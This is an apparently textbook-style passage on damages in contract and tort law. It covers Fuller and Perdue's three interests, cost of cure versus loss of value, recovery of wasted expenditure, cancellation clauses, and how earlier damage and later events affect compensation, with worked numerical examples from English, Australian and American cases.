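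## Expectation, reliance and restitution in contract since 1936

The man on the pier had no duty to act because he had made no promise. A contract can create such a duty, and breaking it is a wrong even if the other side has not yet paid or done anything. Under the rule in *Robinson v Harman*, a court compares the claimant's position with the one performance would have given them. In *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, Fuller and Perdue (1936) asked why courts use that baseline. Lon Fuller taught law at Duke University, where William Perdue was a third-year student.

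### One contract, three awards

Fuller and Perdue identified three interests that a court may protect when it awards damages for a broken promise:

1. The restitution interest. The claimant relied on the promise by giving the defendant something of value. The court makes the defendant return that value.
2. The reliance interest. The claimant spent money or passed up other opportunities because of the promise. The court undoes that harm.
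3. The expectation interest. The court gives the claimant the value of what the defendant promised.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 100 for a machine that is worth 150 to them. They pay 30 in advance and spend 20 on a special floor for it. The seller never delivers, and the floor is useless without the machine.

| Interest | Calculation | Award | Buyer's final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | The advance payment | 30 | 20 worse off than before the contract |
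| Reliance | 30 + 20 | 50 | The same as before the contract |
| Expectation | 150 less the 70 still unpaid | 80 | 30 better off than before the contract |

If the seller had delivered, the buyer would have spent 120 in total and had a machine worth 150, a gain of 30. The award of 80 is that gain plus the 50 already spent. The 50 includes the advance payment, so a buyer who claimed the 80 and also asked for the advance payment back would be claiming that payment twice.

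### Paying for something the buyer never had

Fuller and Perdue thought that restitution had the strongest claim to a court's help and expectation the weakest. Borrowing an argument from Aristotle, they reasoned that if A makes B lose one unit and keeps it, the gap between them grows by two, but if the unit is destroyed, the gap grows by one. A buyer who has neither paid nor prepared anything has not lost a unit. Awarding the expected profit "compensates" the buyer with something they never had. The missing profit counts as a loss only because we already think the seller should have delivered.

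Fuller and Perdue considered several justifications for the expectation measure. People feel injured when someone breaks a promise to them, but courts refuse to enforce many promises even when the breach causes resentment. Another theory treats a contract as a private law made by the parties. Most contracts do not state a penalty for breach, though, so a court could enforce this private law and still compensate only for wasted spending. Fuller and Perdue preferred an economic argument, that in a society built on credit people treat a promise as a present asset, much like property. They noted that this argument is partly circular, since a promise has market value partly because courts enforce it.

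Their own answer adds two practical reasons to the economic argument. One is that reliance is hard to prove, especially when it consists of missed opportunities. When a busy doctor charges the full fee for a missed appointment, the charge can be seen as a claim for lost profit, but it also replaces the income from a patient the doctor could have seen instead. Similarly, suppose the buyer in the example turned down an identical machine at 105. Had they never made the contract, they would have bought that machine and gained 25, so their reliance loss is 75, close to the expectation award of 80. In a perfect market the two sums would be equal.

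The other reason for the expectation measure is that trade works better when people act on agreements. A business that had to prove its reliance might hesitate to rely on a promise. Fuller and Perdue compared the measure to a fine that a city might impose for running a red light on an empty road, both to prevent collisions and to keep traffic moving.

These reasons fit commercial bargains much better than promises of gifts. Fuller and Perdue quoted a debate about an uncle who promises his nephew $1,000 to buy a car. The nephew buys one for $500, and the uncle refuses to pay. Samuel Williston, a leading American contract scholar, thought the uncle owed $1,000 if the nephew had done what was expected of him. But the nephew's reliance is proved at $500, and he gave up no other bargain. Fuller and Perdue suggested that courts may award the larger sum in such cases out of habit or because it is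 easy to calculate, and pointed out that not all courts do.

### Cost of cure and loss of value

Courts that use the expectation measure can still disagree about how much to award. They may award the cost of cure (what it would cost to put the work right) or the loss of value (how much less the property is worth because of the breach).

In *Peevyhouse v Garland Coal & Mining Co* (1962), a couple had leased part of their Oklahoma farm to a company for strip mining. The company promised to restore the land afterwards but did not. The work would have cost about $29,000 and added $300 to the value of the farm. A jury awarded $5,000, but the Supreme Court of Oklahoma cut this to $300 by five votes to four. The majority treated the promise as incidental to the lease's main purpose, mining coal. The dissenters pointed out that the couple had refused to sign without the promise.

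In the House of Lords case *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth* (1995), Stephen Forsyth had ordered a swimming pool with a maximum depth of 7 ft 6 in, and a building to enclose it, for £70,178.74. The pool was only 6 ft 9 in deep, and 6 ft where people would dive. When the builders sued him for the unpaid £39,072, he claimed the cost of a new pool. RICS's *Ruxley Electronics and Constructions Ltd v Forsyth* (1995), a summary of the case, puts that cost at over £21,000 and adds that the missing depth had not reduced the value of the property.

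The trial judge gave Forsyth £2,500 for loss of amenity, meaning the pleasure he would have had from a deeper pool. In *Ruxley Electronics and Construction Ltd v Forsyth* (1994), the Court of Appeal awarded him the full cost of rebuilding, because only a deeper pool could satisfy the personal preference he had bargained for. The House of Lords restored the £2,500. A claimant can recover the cost of cure only if doing the work would be reasonable, and here the cost was out of all proportion to the benefit.

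The judges all measured Forsyth's loss against a pool 7 ft 6 in deep, but they disagreed about how to value the difference in money. The trial judge did not believe that Forsyth would rebuild, so an award of £21,000 would probably have left him with the shallow pool and the money. Forsyth later promised the court that he would spend the damages on a new pool, but the House of Lords did not let him create a loss by making that promise.

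A rule that looked only at market value would have given him nothing. Lord Mustill objected that a householder may value a feature more highly than the market does. *Damages on Construction not as Agreed*, a case summary, quotes him saying that judges are used to putting figures on intangible things. On that approach the Peevyhouses should probably have received more than $300, since they lived on the farm and had insisted on the promise. The award also let the company keep nearly all the money it had saved by breaking the promise. Disgorgement, an order to hand over such a saving, would be a gain-based award rather than compensation.

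### Wasted spending when nobody can prove a profit

The expectation measure requires a value for performance, and sometimes no one can determine it. In the second part of their article, Fuller and Perdue (1937) collected cases in which courts refused to guess at a claimant's profits but awarded what the claimant had spent.

In an extreme example from the High Court of Australia, *McRae v Commonwealth Disposals Commission* (1951), the Commission sold two brothers the wreck of an oil tanker for £285 and said it lay on Jourmaund Reef, off Papua. The brothers fitted out a salvage expedition and found neither the tanker nor the reef. The court could not value a wreck that did not exist, so it awarded them the £285 they had paid and £3,000 for the expedition. The Commission argued that they might have lost the money anyway, because a real wreck might have been worthless. The judges held that the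 Commission had to prove this.

In *Anglia Television v Reed* (1972), the actor Robert Reed agreed to star in a television film and then pulled out because he was already committed elsewhere. Anglia could not find a replacement and abandoned the film. It could not say what profit the film would have made, so it claimed the £2,750 it had spent. The Court of Appeal awarded the whole sum, although Anglia had spent most of it before Reed signed.

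Sometimes a claimant would have lost money even if the other side had performed. Fuller and Perdue give the example of a contractor who has spent $5,000 on a job when the customer breaks the contract, and who would have lost $1,000 by finishing it. They thought most courts would award $4,000. They proposed as a general formula that a court should not knowingly put a claimant in a better position than full performance would have.

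Judge Learned Hand, of a federal appeals court, limited reliance damages in *L. Albert & Son v Armstrong Rubber Co* (1949). A manufacturer had agreed to buy four machines for reconditioning rubber and had spent about $3,000 on a foundation for them. The seller delivered two of them far too late. Hand let the buyer recover the cost of the foundation, less any amount the seller could prove the buyer would have lost if the contract had been performed.

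The next table returns to the earlier example and changes only what the machine would have been worth to the buyer.

| Value of the machine | Buyer's result if the seller delivers | Expectation award | Spending so far | Advance payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Gain of 30 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 120 | Breaks even | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 110 | Loss of 10 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| 90 | Loss of 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

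If the seller can prove that the machine would have been worth only 110, Hand's rule reduces the buyer's claim for spending from 50 to 40. Otherwise, the buyer gets 50.

The limit often does not apply to restitution. In *Bush v Canfield*, a Connecticut case from 1818, a buyer paid $5,000 in advance for flour, and its market value then fell $3,000 below the full contract price. The seller never delivered, and the buyer recovered the whole $5,000, although they would have lost $3,000 if the flour had been delivered. The buyer in the last row of the table would likewise prefer to reclaim the 30 paid in advance rather than accept 20.

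The limit is also higher than the contract price in some cases. In *Nurse v Barns* (1664), a man paid £10 for six months' use of some premises and laid in stock for his business. The owner kept him out, and he recovered £500 for the loss on his stock. Fuller and Perdue defended the award because the stock was not part of the price of the lease, and nothing suggested that the lease was a bad bargain. They took the proper limit to be what the whole venture would have earned, but admitted that a court could seldom work this out.

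### The hangar at Cessnock

The High Court of Australia's *Cessnock City Council v 123 259 932 Pty Ltd* (2024) is the fullest recent treatment of wasted spending. The council wanted to develop an airport it owned in New South Wales, and agreed to grant a company a 30-year lease of a plot there, Lot 104, which did not yet exist as a separate piece of land. It also promised to take all reasonable action to register a plan dividing up the site. The company built an aircraft hangar on the plot, but the council broke that promise, the plan was never registered and the company got no lease.

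The company could not show what it would have earned over 30 years, and the trial judge awarded only nominal damages. The New South Wales Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and all seven High Court judges upheld the reversal. Lawyers' notes on the case report different sums. *High Court holds that 'fair winds' permit recovery of expenditure* (Rudge, Stephens and colleagues, 2024) gives A$3,697,234.41 for damages and interest together, while *Recovery of wasted expenditure* gives damages of A$6,154,459.40.

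The company still had to prove its loss, but the council's breach had made it uncertain how the business would have done. According to Bar News' *Presumption of recoupment not confined to cases of 'impossibility' of proof* (2024), the court held that in this situation it assumes the claimant would at least have earned back what it spent, which helps the claimant discharge the burden of proof. The council then had to produce evidence that the company would not have done so, and failed. As the note's title indicates, the company did not have to show that proving its profits was impossible.

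This approach keeps the legal burden on the claimant, whereas the judges in *McRae* put it on the Commission. The difference is probably small in practice, but it could matter where the defendant has produced good evidence of a losing venture and the court finds the evidence evenly balanced. Defendants naturally complain that they know much less about the claimant's business than the claimant does. Under this approach, a court can respond by giving the assumption less weight where the claimant could easily have produced better evidence.

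### A separate baseline or a presumption

The reliance measure seems to have its own baseline, the position the claimant would be in if the parties had never made the contract. *Anglia* is hard to explain on that basis. Anglia had spent most of the £2,750 before it signed Reed, so that money would count as a loss only if Anglia would otherwise have signed another actor. If Reed had performed, the film might have earned back the full £2,750.

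The limit for losing contracts supports the same conclusion. A buyer whose machine would have been worth only 90 is still 50 worse off than if they had never made the contract. A court that measured loss against a world without the contract would have no reason to ask what the machine would have been worth.

Six of the seven judges in *Cessnock* concluded that an award for wasted spending is the expectation measure with a presumption added. In the table, the buyer breaks even when the machine is worth 120, and at that value the expectation award equals the buyer's spending. A court that awards 50 in effect assumes the machine is worth 120. Fuller and Perdue noted the same assumption in a footnote in 1937.

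Chief Justice Gageler agreed with Lord Justice Coulson's suggestion in *Soteria Insurance v IBM* (2022), an English Court of Appeal case, that wasted spending is a separate kind of loss. The contract in *Soteria* excluded claims for lost profit, revenue and savings, but the court let an insurer recover more than £80 million that it had wasted on a computer system. If wasted spending merely stands in for the income that would have repaid it, the exclusion arguably covered the insurer's claim. Hearsay, an Australian provider of legal training, expects *Cessnock* to lead commercial lawyers to draft clauses that expressly deal with wasted spending.

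The six judges seem right about cases like *Anglia* and *Cessnock*, but courts sometimes use a true no-contract baseline. This is why the buyer of the fake watch gets £50 when suing in tort for the false statement. Another example is the old exception under which honest sellers of land with bad title had to reimburse the buyer only for payments and some expenses. Fuller and Perdue explained it partly by the hardship of making such sellers pay for a lost profit. The exception applied even if the buyer could prove that the land was a bargain, so it was not a presumption about what the buyer would have earned.

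### Critics of the three interests

Daniel Friedmann objected in *The Performance Interest in Contract Damages* (1995) that Fuller and Perdue were wrong to rank reliance above expectation. A contract, he argued, gives the buyer a right to performance, and damages replace what that right was worth. The word "expectation" makes this right sound like a mere hope. Property law works the same way. If someone destroys a painting that its owner received as a gift, the owner recovers its value despite having spent nothing on it. Fuller and Perdue would ask why a promise should create a right as strong as ownership. Friedmann could answer that the law has to decide who is entitled to what before it can measure any loss, including the loss of a painting.

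*The Expectation and Reliance Interests in Contract Theory* makes the related complaint that theorists since Fuller and Perdue have judged contract law by ideas from outside it and failed to explain it in its own terms.

Richard Craswell argued against the classification itself in 2000. He wrote that modern theories of contract make little use of the three interests, whatever view they take of damages, and that the interests do not describe the case law well either. He thought it would be more useful to ask whether an award is about equal to, above or below the expectation measure. On the machine contract, that approach would treat the 30 and the 50 only as awards below 80. This loses some information, because a court may have a good reason to return an advance payment that does not apply to reimbursing the cost of a floor.

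Klass, in *Fuller & Perdue*, highlights Fuller and Perdue's distinction between the motive for an award and its measure, which survives much of this criticism. A court may award the expectation sum to protect reliance, because expectation is easier to calculate. If so, the size of an award does not reveal its purpose, and a court that orders compensation for wasted spending may be trying to protect an expectation.

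Steven Shavell objected in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (1980) that expectation damages can lead buyers to spend too much before a breach. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the seller will not deliver the machine, and the buyer can raise its value from 150 to 162 by spending another 10 on the floor. The extra 12 is useful only if the machine arrives, so on average it is worth 0.75 × 12 = 9, less than its cost. But a buyer who is sure of full expectation damages gets the 12 either way, because the award rises from 80 to 92. The buyer will therefore spend the 10 and gain 2, while the seller's expected bill rises by 0.25 × 12 = 3.

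Reliance damages do not cure this. If the seller fails to deliver, the buyer gets the extra 10 back, and otherwise they gain 2, so they still have reason to spend it. A fixed sum agreed in advance would work better, because it does not rise with the buyer's spending. The remoteness rule also helps when the spending is unusual and the seller could not have foreseen it. Shavell's point is awkward for Fuller and Perdue's defence of expectation damages, which rested partly on the value of encouraging people to rely on agreements. (Damages also affect whether the seller breaks the contract at all, which is the subject of the theory of efficient breach.)

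### Cancelling the purchase of a ship

In the cases so far, the defendant's failure ended the deal or spoiled its result. Many contracts let one side cancel if the other is late, and when that side cancels, it is less clear who caused the loss of the bargain. The UK Supreme Court dealt with that problem in *Great Asia Maritime Limited v Orion Shipping and Trading LLC* (2026), known as *The Lila Lisbon* after the ship.

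In June 2021, Great Asia agreed to buy the ship from Orion for $15 million. Orion sent her on another voyage and did not have her ready by the agreed date, so Great Asia cancelled, as clause 14 of the contract allowed. By then she was worth $16.85 million. The clause gave buyers "due compensation" for their loss if the sellers' "proven negligence" caused the delay. Arbitrators awarded Great Asia the difference, $1.85 million. The High Court set the award aside, and the Court of Appeal restored it.

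Orion relied on *Financings Ltd v Baldock* (1963). In that case, a finance company ended a hire-purchase agreement, as its terms allowed, after the customer missed two instalments. The company recovered only the overdue payments. Lawyers have explained the case by saying that the decision to cancel, rather than the breach, causes the loss of the bargain, unless the breach is repudiatory, meaning serious enough to let the other side end the contract under the general law.

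On that explanation, the court measures loss from an unusual baseline. If Orion had been ready on time, Great Asia would have had a ship worth $1.85 million more than it paid. If Great Asia had accepted the ship late, it would have kept most or all of that gain and lost only what the delay cost. The *Financings* argument uses late acceptance as the baseline, although Great Asia had a right to refuse the late ship.

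The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Orion's appeal. The judges relied mainly on the wording of clause 14, which covered "loss" without qualification, and on how courts and the shipping trade had long understood it. They also thought it made little commercial sense to let negligent sellers keep the ship and profit from its rise in value. Orion argued that a contract needs clear words to give a party more than the general law would. The court rejected this argument for buyers who have suffered a loss, but would require clear words before awarding compensation to someone who has lost nothing.

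Because clause 14 settled the matter, the judges did not decide whether *Financings* was right, but they doubted its reasoning. Russell and Reckenrich (2026), in *The Lila Lisbon in the Supreme Court*, quote the judges' observation that a party who ends a contract after a repudiatory breach also chooses to do so. If choosing to end a contract breaks the chain of causation, it should do so there too, yet courts have always awarded damages for the lost bargain in such cases. Orion also accepted that a buyer who cancels under clause 14 can recover wasted expenses, although its own argument would logically have ruled this out.

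Russell and Reckenrich, who acted for Orion, think these remarks leave *Financings* open to a future challenge. The Supreme Court of Canada had already departed from that line of cases in *Keneric Tractor Sales v Langille* (1987). In England the rule still stands for contracts without an express compensation clause. The rule can be defended as fair, because a clause may allow cancellation for a very minor breach, and a party who cancels over one may not deserve the full value of the bargain. That argument is about which losses the defendant should have to pay for, and does not show that the breach had no part in causing them.

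## Earlier damage and later events since 1932

In *Dillon v Twin State Gas & Electric Co* (1932), a 14-year-old boy climbed onto the frame of a New Hampshire bridge, lost his balance, grabbed an electric wire to save himself and was electrocuted. The state's highest court let the claim against the power company go to a jury, but held that the damages depended on what the fall would have done to him. If the fall would have killed him anyway, the company owed nothing except for any pain from the shock. If he would have survived with a disability, the company owed only what he could have earned in that condition.

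The boy was uninjured just before he touched the wire, so a court that used his position before the wrong would have valued the working life of a healthy person. The New Hampshire judges instead used the position he would have been in without the wrong, in which he was still falling. As with Teng's bicycle, the two positions differ only because something other than the wrong was about to happen.

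### Damage that was already there

A negligent driver hit a Rolls-Royce, and two weeks later a second negligent driver hit it again. The first collision had made a £75 respray necessary, and the same respray would repair the damage from the second. The owners had won a £75 judgment against the first driver but, according to e-lawresources' *Performance Cars Ltd v Abraham*, had never received the money, so they sued the second driver for it.

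In *Performance Cars Ltd v Abraham* (1961), the Court of Appeal rejected the owners' £75 claim against the second driver to hit their car, because the car already needed respraying when he hit it. Lord Evershed conceded that the order of the collisions might be "unfortunate" for the owners (quoted on swarb.co.uk). If the second driver had hit the car first, he would have owed the £75.

The UK Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024), which concerned Japanese knotweed, an invasive plant that can lower the value of a house. The knotweed had spread from the council's land to Marc Davies's plot well before he bought it in 2004. The council had committed no wrong at that time. By 2013 it should have known of the risk from published information, but it did not start a proper treatment programme until 2018. The Court of Appeal allowed Davies to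 recover £4,900 for the loss in value that would remain after treatment. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision because the value had fallen long before 2013 and nobody had shown that the council's delay increased the loss.

Davies also argued that the stigma of knotweed fades after treatment, so his land would have recovered some of its value by 2018 if the council had started treatment in 2013. The judges rejected this because he had not raised it properly or produced evidence of the amount, but the argument is good in principle. If the £4,900 would have shrunk to £3,000, the council's delay cost him £1,900. A comparison with the land as it stood in 2013 would miss that loss, because his position would have improved without the wrong.

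In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Athey v Leonati* (1996), a man with a history of back trouble was in two car accidents. Some months later, he herniated a disc while stretching at a gym. The trial judge attributed 25 per cent of the herniation to the accidents and awarded that share of the damages. The Supreme Court awarded full damages. Justice Major reasoned that a negligent driver whose contribution was necessary to an injury must pay for the whole injury, even if other causes contributed more.

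Canadian lawyers distinguish a thin skull, which makes an injury worse than expected (the eggshell-skull rule), from a crumbling skull, which would have deteriorated anyway. If Athey's disc would certainly have herniated ten years later without the accidents, the drivers would owe him for ten years of disability. If there was a 30 per cent chance that it would have herniated by then, a court would take 30 per cent off the damages for the later years. The trial judge's 25 per cent was a share of the cause, not the chance that the disc would have failed without the accidents. The judge had found no measurable risk of that, so there was nothing to deduct.

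Justice Major used "original position" to mean the position the claimant would have been in without the negligence. If he had meant the position before the negligence, as the phrase suggests, the award would be the same whether or not the claimant had a crumbling skull (an existing condition that would have worsened anyway).

### A crime and an illness

In September 1964, a car hit Mr Baker on Mitcham Common and left him with a stiff ankle. In November 1967, before his claim came to trial, a man demanding money shot him in the same leg, and surgeons had to amputate it. The trial judge valued the harm from the car accident at £1,600 but awarded £1,200 because Baker was partly to blame for it. The Court of Appeal held that the driver did not have to pay for the years after the shooting, since the injured ankle was gone.

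The House of Lords restored the £1,200 in *Baker v Willoughby* (1969). Lord Reid reasoned that damages compensate people for what they can no longer do, and that the shooting had not given Baker back any of the mobility or earning power he had lost. His disability now had two causes, and the driver was still responsible for one of them.

Twelve years later the same court reached a different result in *Jobling v Associated Dairies Ltd* (1981). Mr Jobling had slipped at work in January 1973 and injured his back, and by 1976 he could do only sedentary work. That year he developed myelopathy, a spinal cord disease unconnected with the accident, and by the end of the year he could not work at all. The trial judge awarded him £6,825 for loss of earnings from then on. The House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal that his employers did not owe this sum.

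In a simplified example, a negligent driver injures a claimant who has ten working years left, reducing what they can earn from £30,000 a year to £20,000. At the start of the fourth year, a second event leaves the claimant unable to work.

| Yearly earnings | Years 1–3 | Years 4–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither event | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Accident only | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Second event only | £30,000 | Nothing |
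| Both, as happened | £20,000 | Nothing |

Over the ten years the claimant loses £240,000. The next table ignores discounting and shows how the courts would divide that sum.

| Second event | Driver owes | Robber owes | Left with the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness, as in *Jobling* | £30,000 (3 × £10,000) | – | £210,000 |
| Shooting, as in *Baker* | £100,000 (10 × £10,000) | £140,000 (7 × £20,000) | Nothing |
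| Shooting, if treated like an illness | £30,000 | £140,000 | £70,000 |

The illness row follows from the ordinary subtraction. Without the accident, the claimant would still have fallen ill and earned nothing from the fourth year, so the driver's wrong made no difference to earnings in those years. The same reasoning leaves the claimant £70,000 short in the shooting case. Either the accident or the shooting alone would have removed £10,000 a year from the fourth year onwards, so each wrongdoer can say that the other would have caused that part of the loss.

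Lord Reid's explanation does not distinguish between the two cases. He relied on a decision about a colliery worker who had an accident and then developed heart disease, and he said that a month in bed with an unrelated illness would not reduce an accident victim's damages. On that view Jobling should have kept his £6,825. Lord Wilberforce concluded in *Jobling* that the theory of two causes did not work as a general solution.

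He preferred, with reservations, an argument based on what lawyers call the vicissitudes of life. When courts estimate future earnings, they already deduct for the risk of illness. If the illness arrives before the trial, the court should not speculate about something it knows. This supports the result in *Jobling*, but it does not by itself explain why a crime is different. An Alberta court suggested in *Penner v Mitchell* (1978) counting only events for which nobody is to blame, on the theory that people do not normally expect to be the victim of a tort. Lord Wilberforce pointed out that a court would then have to decide who was to blame for the later event, often without hearing from that person. He also noticed that the vicissitudes argument is partly circular, because a deduction for possible illness is fair only if actual illness should reduce damages, which was the question in the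 case.

He doubted that any general rule could be fair. Baker might have received money from a public fund for victims of crime on top of his damages, and Jobling was presumably entitled to state sickness benefits, so nobody could tell from the damages alone whether either man had received too much or too little.

The best explanation is probably the £70,000 gap, which Lord Pearson described in *Baker*. Two people together wrongfully caused the whole loss, and it would be unjust for the claimant to recover less because there were two of them. Teng defends excluding other wrongs from the comparison world on similar grounds. When the later event is an illness, there is no second wrongdoer, and the claimant would have had to bear the illness even without the accident.

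The Court of Appeal had tried to make the robbers pay for the gap, reasoning that they had reduced the value of Baker's claim against the driver. This is logical enough, since his claim would have been larger without the shooting. Lord Pearson doubted that a court could award damages for such a remote loss, and added that robbers may be impossible to find or have no money. The solution in *Baker* still has an odd consequence for the driver. In the example, the driver owes £100,000 if a robber fires the gun but only £30,000 if it goes off through no one's fault.

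*Baker* and *Performance Cars* are consistent if one considers both wrongdoers. The robber's baseline includes the earlier accident, while the driver's leaves out the later shooting, so the driver pays the £70,000 because his wrong came first. If a court left out the other wrong for both of them, the claimant would collect that sum twice, and if it included the other wrong for both, nobody would pay it.

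### Two causes at once

That solution doesn't work when the two wrongs happen at the same time. Suppose two hunters negligently fire into a forest at the same moment. One bullet hits a walker in the head and the other hits him in the heart, and either would have killed him. He would have died even if only one hunter had fired, so the but-for test implies that neither hunter caused his death, which is plainly wrong. Lawyers call this overdetermination. The law holds each hunter liable for the full damages, although the family can collect them only once.

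The American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A wrong is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, which gives the test its usual name, NESS. It works as follows:

1. Find a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm.
2. Remove anything the set does not need in order to be enough.
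3. If the wrong is still in the set, it is a cause.

For the first hunter, the set of conditions sufficient for death contains a living walker and that hunter's bullet in the head. The set is sufficient without the second bullet but not without the first, so the first shot is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second shot. Under Wright's test, a wrong is a cause if it was necessary to at least one sufficient set, whereas the but-for test requires that the harm would not have happened without the wrong. When there is only one sufficient set, the two tests give the same result.

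The test can also separate a real cause from an event that came too late. If a negligently started fire burns down a house ten minutes before a lightning fire reaches the ruins, the lightning fire is not a cause. Any sufficient set containing the lightning fire would also have to include a house still standing when it arrived, and the house had already burned down.

Even when the defendant's act caused the loss, a court must still decide how much the defendant should pay. In *Kingston v Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), two fires joined and destroyed a property in Wisconsin. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The railway was responsible for one, and nobody knew who had started the other. The court said that the railway would owe nothing if the other fire was natural, but would be liable for the whole loss if a person had wrongfully started it. The railway had to prove which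 it was. On Wright's test, the railway's fire was a cause whether the other fire was natural or wrongful. The court's distinction also separates *Jobling* from *Baker*, but here it applied to events that happened at the same time.

The House of Lords faced a different problem in *Kuwait Airways Corporation v Iraqi Airways Company (Nos 4 and 5)* (2002). When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its forces seized Kuwait Airways' aircraft, and the Iraqi government transferred them to Iraqi Airways. If Iraqi Airways had refused them, the government would probably have kept them itself, which would also have been wrongful. The judges did not let Iraqi Airways rely on that. Lord Nicholls reasoned that everyone who commits conversion, the tort of dealing with someone else's goods as one's own, keeps the owner out of possession, and that an earlier taker's wrong does not excuse a later taker.

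This appears to conflict with *Performance Cars*, where the earlier wrong did help the later wrongdoer. The difference may be that the second driver could do nothing about a respray the car already needed, whereas Iraqi Airways could have ended its part in Kuwait Airways' loss by returning the aircraft.

### A war and an export ban

A contract can also lose its value after one side breaks it. In *The Golden Victory* (2007), a company had chartered a ship until December 2005 but abandoned the contract four years early, in December 2001. The contract let either side cancel if war broke out between certain countries, including the United States and Iraq. An arbitrator found that in December 2001 a well-informed person would have thought such a war possible but not probable. War broke out in March 2003, before the claim was decided, and the arbitrator found that the company would have cancelled.

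The House of Lords held by three to two that the owners could recover only for the period up to the outbreak of war. Lord Bingham, dissenting, thought the owners had lost a charter with four years to run, and that the court should value it as the market would have on the day the contract ended. A business could then work out its claim immediately and settle it. If the charterers had promptly paid what they owed, the claim would have been settled before the war, and he did not see why they should gain from the delay.

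The majority gave more weight to accuracy. The owners' right to four years' hire had never been certain, because the war clause was part of the bargain. An award covering the full term would have left them better off than performance would have.

Suppose the charter was worth $1 million a year more to the owners than a new one, and on the day of breach there was a 10 per cent chance of a war that would end the charter after a year.

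| Method | No war | War |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the day of breach | $3.7 million | $3.7 million |
| Value with hindsight | $4 million | $1 million |

The first figure is $3.7 million, made up of $1 million for the first year and 90 per cent of $3 million for the rest. The second method produces the same sum on average (0.9 × $4 million + 0.1 × $1 million). Using hindsight therefore doesn't favour charterers as a group, and a charterer who delays in the hope of a war may end up paying $4 million. The methods differ in who bears the risk after the breach. Lord Bingham's method replaces a risky charter with a fixed sum. The majority left the risk of war with the owners, who would have borne it if the charterers had kept to the contract.

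In *Bunge v Nidera* (2015), the UK Supreme Court extended the majority's approach to a contract for a single delivery, although some lawyers had thought it might apply only to contracts performed over a long period. Bunge had agreed to sell 25,000 tonnes of Russian wheat for shipment in late August 2010. On 5 August, Russia announced an export ban from the 15th. Bunge cancelled on the 9th, which was too early, because Russia might still have lifted the ban before the wheat was due. Nidera treated the contract as over and claimed $3,062,500, the difference between the contract price and the higher market price.

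Russia did not lift the ban, so Bunge could lawfully have cancelled when the time for shipment came. The court awarded only nominal damages. The trade's standard contract based damages on the market price on the date of default, but the judges did not think this required a court to ignore later events. Lord Sumption accepted that certainty matters in commerce, but thought it could rarely justify a substantial award to someone who had lost nothing.

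The argument for certainty is perhaps stronger in a case like *The Golden Victory*, where the parties could have settled the claim more than a year before the war, than in *Bunge*, where the ban was already public when the seller cancelled. The argument also matters less when parties can state clearly in their contract that damages are fixed as of the day of breach.

### Perry's case for looking back

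None of these courts used the injured person's position before the wrong as its general baseline, but Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, defends using it to decide whether someone has suffered harm. He criticizes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's test, under which a person is harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the other person's action.

Perry imagines a fire that burns down a house just as a second fire would have reached it. Under Feinberg's test, the first fire harms nobody, because the second would have destroyed the house anyway. The test also counts too much as harm, since people would often be better off if someone had helped them, but failing to help is usually different from harming. Perry therefore argues that a person is harmed only if one of their interests, such as health or property, has become worse over time.

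If the second fire was natural, Perry accepts that the person who started the first may not have to pay damages for the house. But he regards this as a moral judgment about fairness, not a consequence of what compensation means. To the objection that paying the owner for a doomed house would be a windfall, he answers that letting the wrongdoer off would be one too. He treats being worse off than one would have been as one factor among several, so other factors can outweigh it when the second fire was someone else's wrong. This view fits *Kingston* and *Baker* well, but Perry admits that he would like a better justification for the usual rule.

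The legal scholar John Goldberg raised difficulties for Perry's account of harm. Perry adapts one of them into a case in which someone damages a woman's body before she becomes pregnant, so that her child never develops two arms. The child seems to have been harmed but has never lost an arm. Similarly, a person who stops a patient from recovering does not make the patient more ill than before. Perry suggests that in both cases someone interfered with the victim's natural potential. He acknowledges the danger that this answer comes close to a test of what would have happened without the interference.

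The objection is more serious for damages. Robinson never had the cheap lease that Harman promised him, and CCC had never earned a wage. A court that looked only at the past would award them nothing for these losses. Claimants prove lost profits and earnings by relying on events that never happened, and Teng argues that a wrongdoer should be able to use the same method to show that there was no loss. It would be hard to justify counting a promotion Jobling might have received while ignoring the disease he actually had.

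The usual rule also has a hard case, in which a taxi driver negligently crashes and breaks a passenger's leg, so the passenger misses a flight that crashes and kills everyone on board. Without the wrong, the passenger would be dead, and a simple subtraction suggests that the driver owes nothing. Perry thinks the driver should probably pay, because the benefit was a coincidence. Courts similarly refuse to make a negligent driver pay when a delay happens to put someone under a falling tree. The Australian judges in *Cattanach* would presumably reach the same result for a different reason, which is that staying alive benefits a different interest from the one the broken leg affects.

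English law comes closest to a backward-looking measure of loss in cases of property damage. In *Burdis v Livsey* (2002), the Court of Appeal treated the loss as fixed at the moment of damage. A car owner could recover the reasonable cost of repairs even though the agreement under which a company had financed them was unenforceable, so she never had to pay for them.

One reason for the exception is that property has a market price. Until A destroyed the bicycle in Teng's example, B could have sold it to a buyer who did not know what C was going to do later that day. Lord Bingham valued the charter in much the same way, and Lord Pearson came close to this approach when he called Baker's accident an immediate "devaluation" of the man. In *The Golden Victory* and *Jobling*, the House of Lords took later events into account instead of fixing the loss at the time of the wrong.

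The exception for property covers the damage itself but not all the losses that follow. In *Carslogie Steamship v Royal Norwegian Government* (1952), a collision damaged a ship, and a storm then damaged her so badly that she needed repairs before she could sail again. The yard repaired both sets of damage at the same time. Those responsible for the collision did not have to compensate her owners for the time she was out of use, because the storm repairs would have kept her in the yard anyway.

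## Pain and lost enjoyment of life since 1964

When a negligent driver leaves someone paralysed, a court can add up the cost of care and the lost wages, but it can't value the injury itself by the cost of repair, as it could with a damaged ship. In the comparison world, the claimant walks, sleeps without pain and plays football on Sundays. That world is easy enough to describe, but it is harder to say exactly what the claimant has lost by not living in it, and harder still to price that loss.

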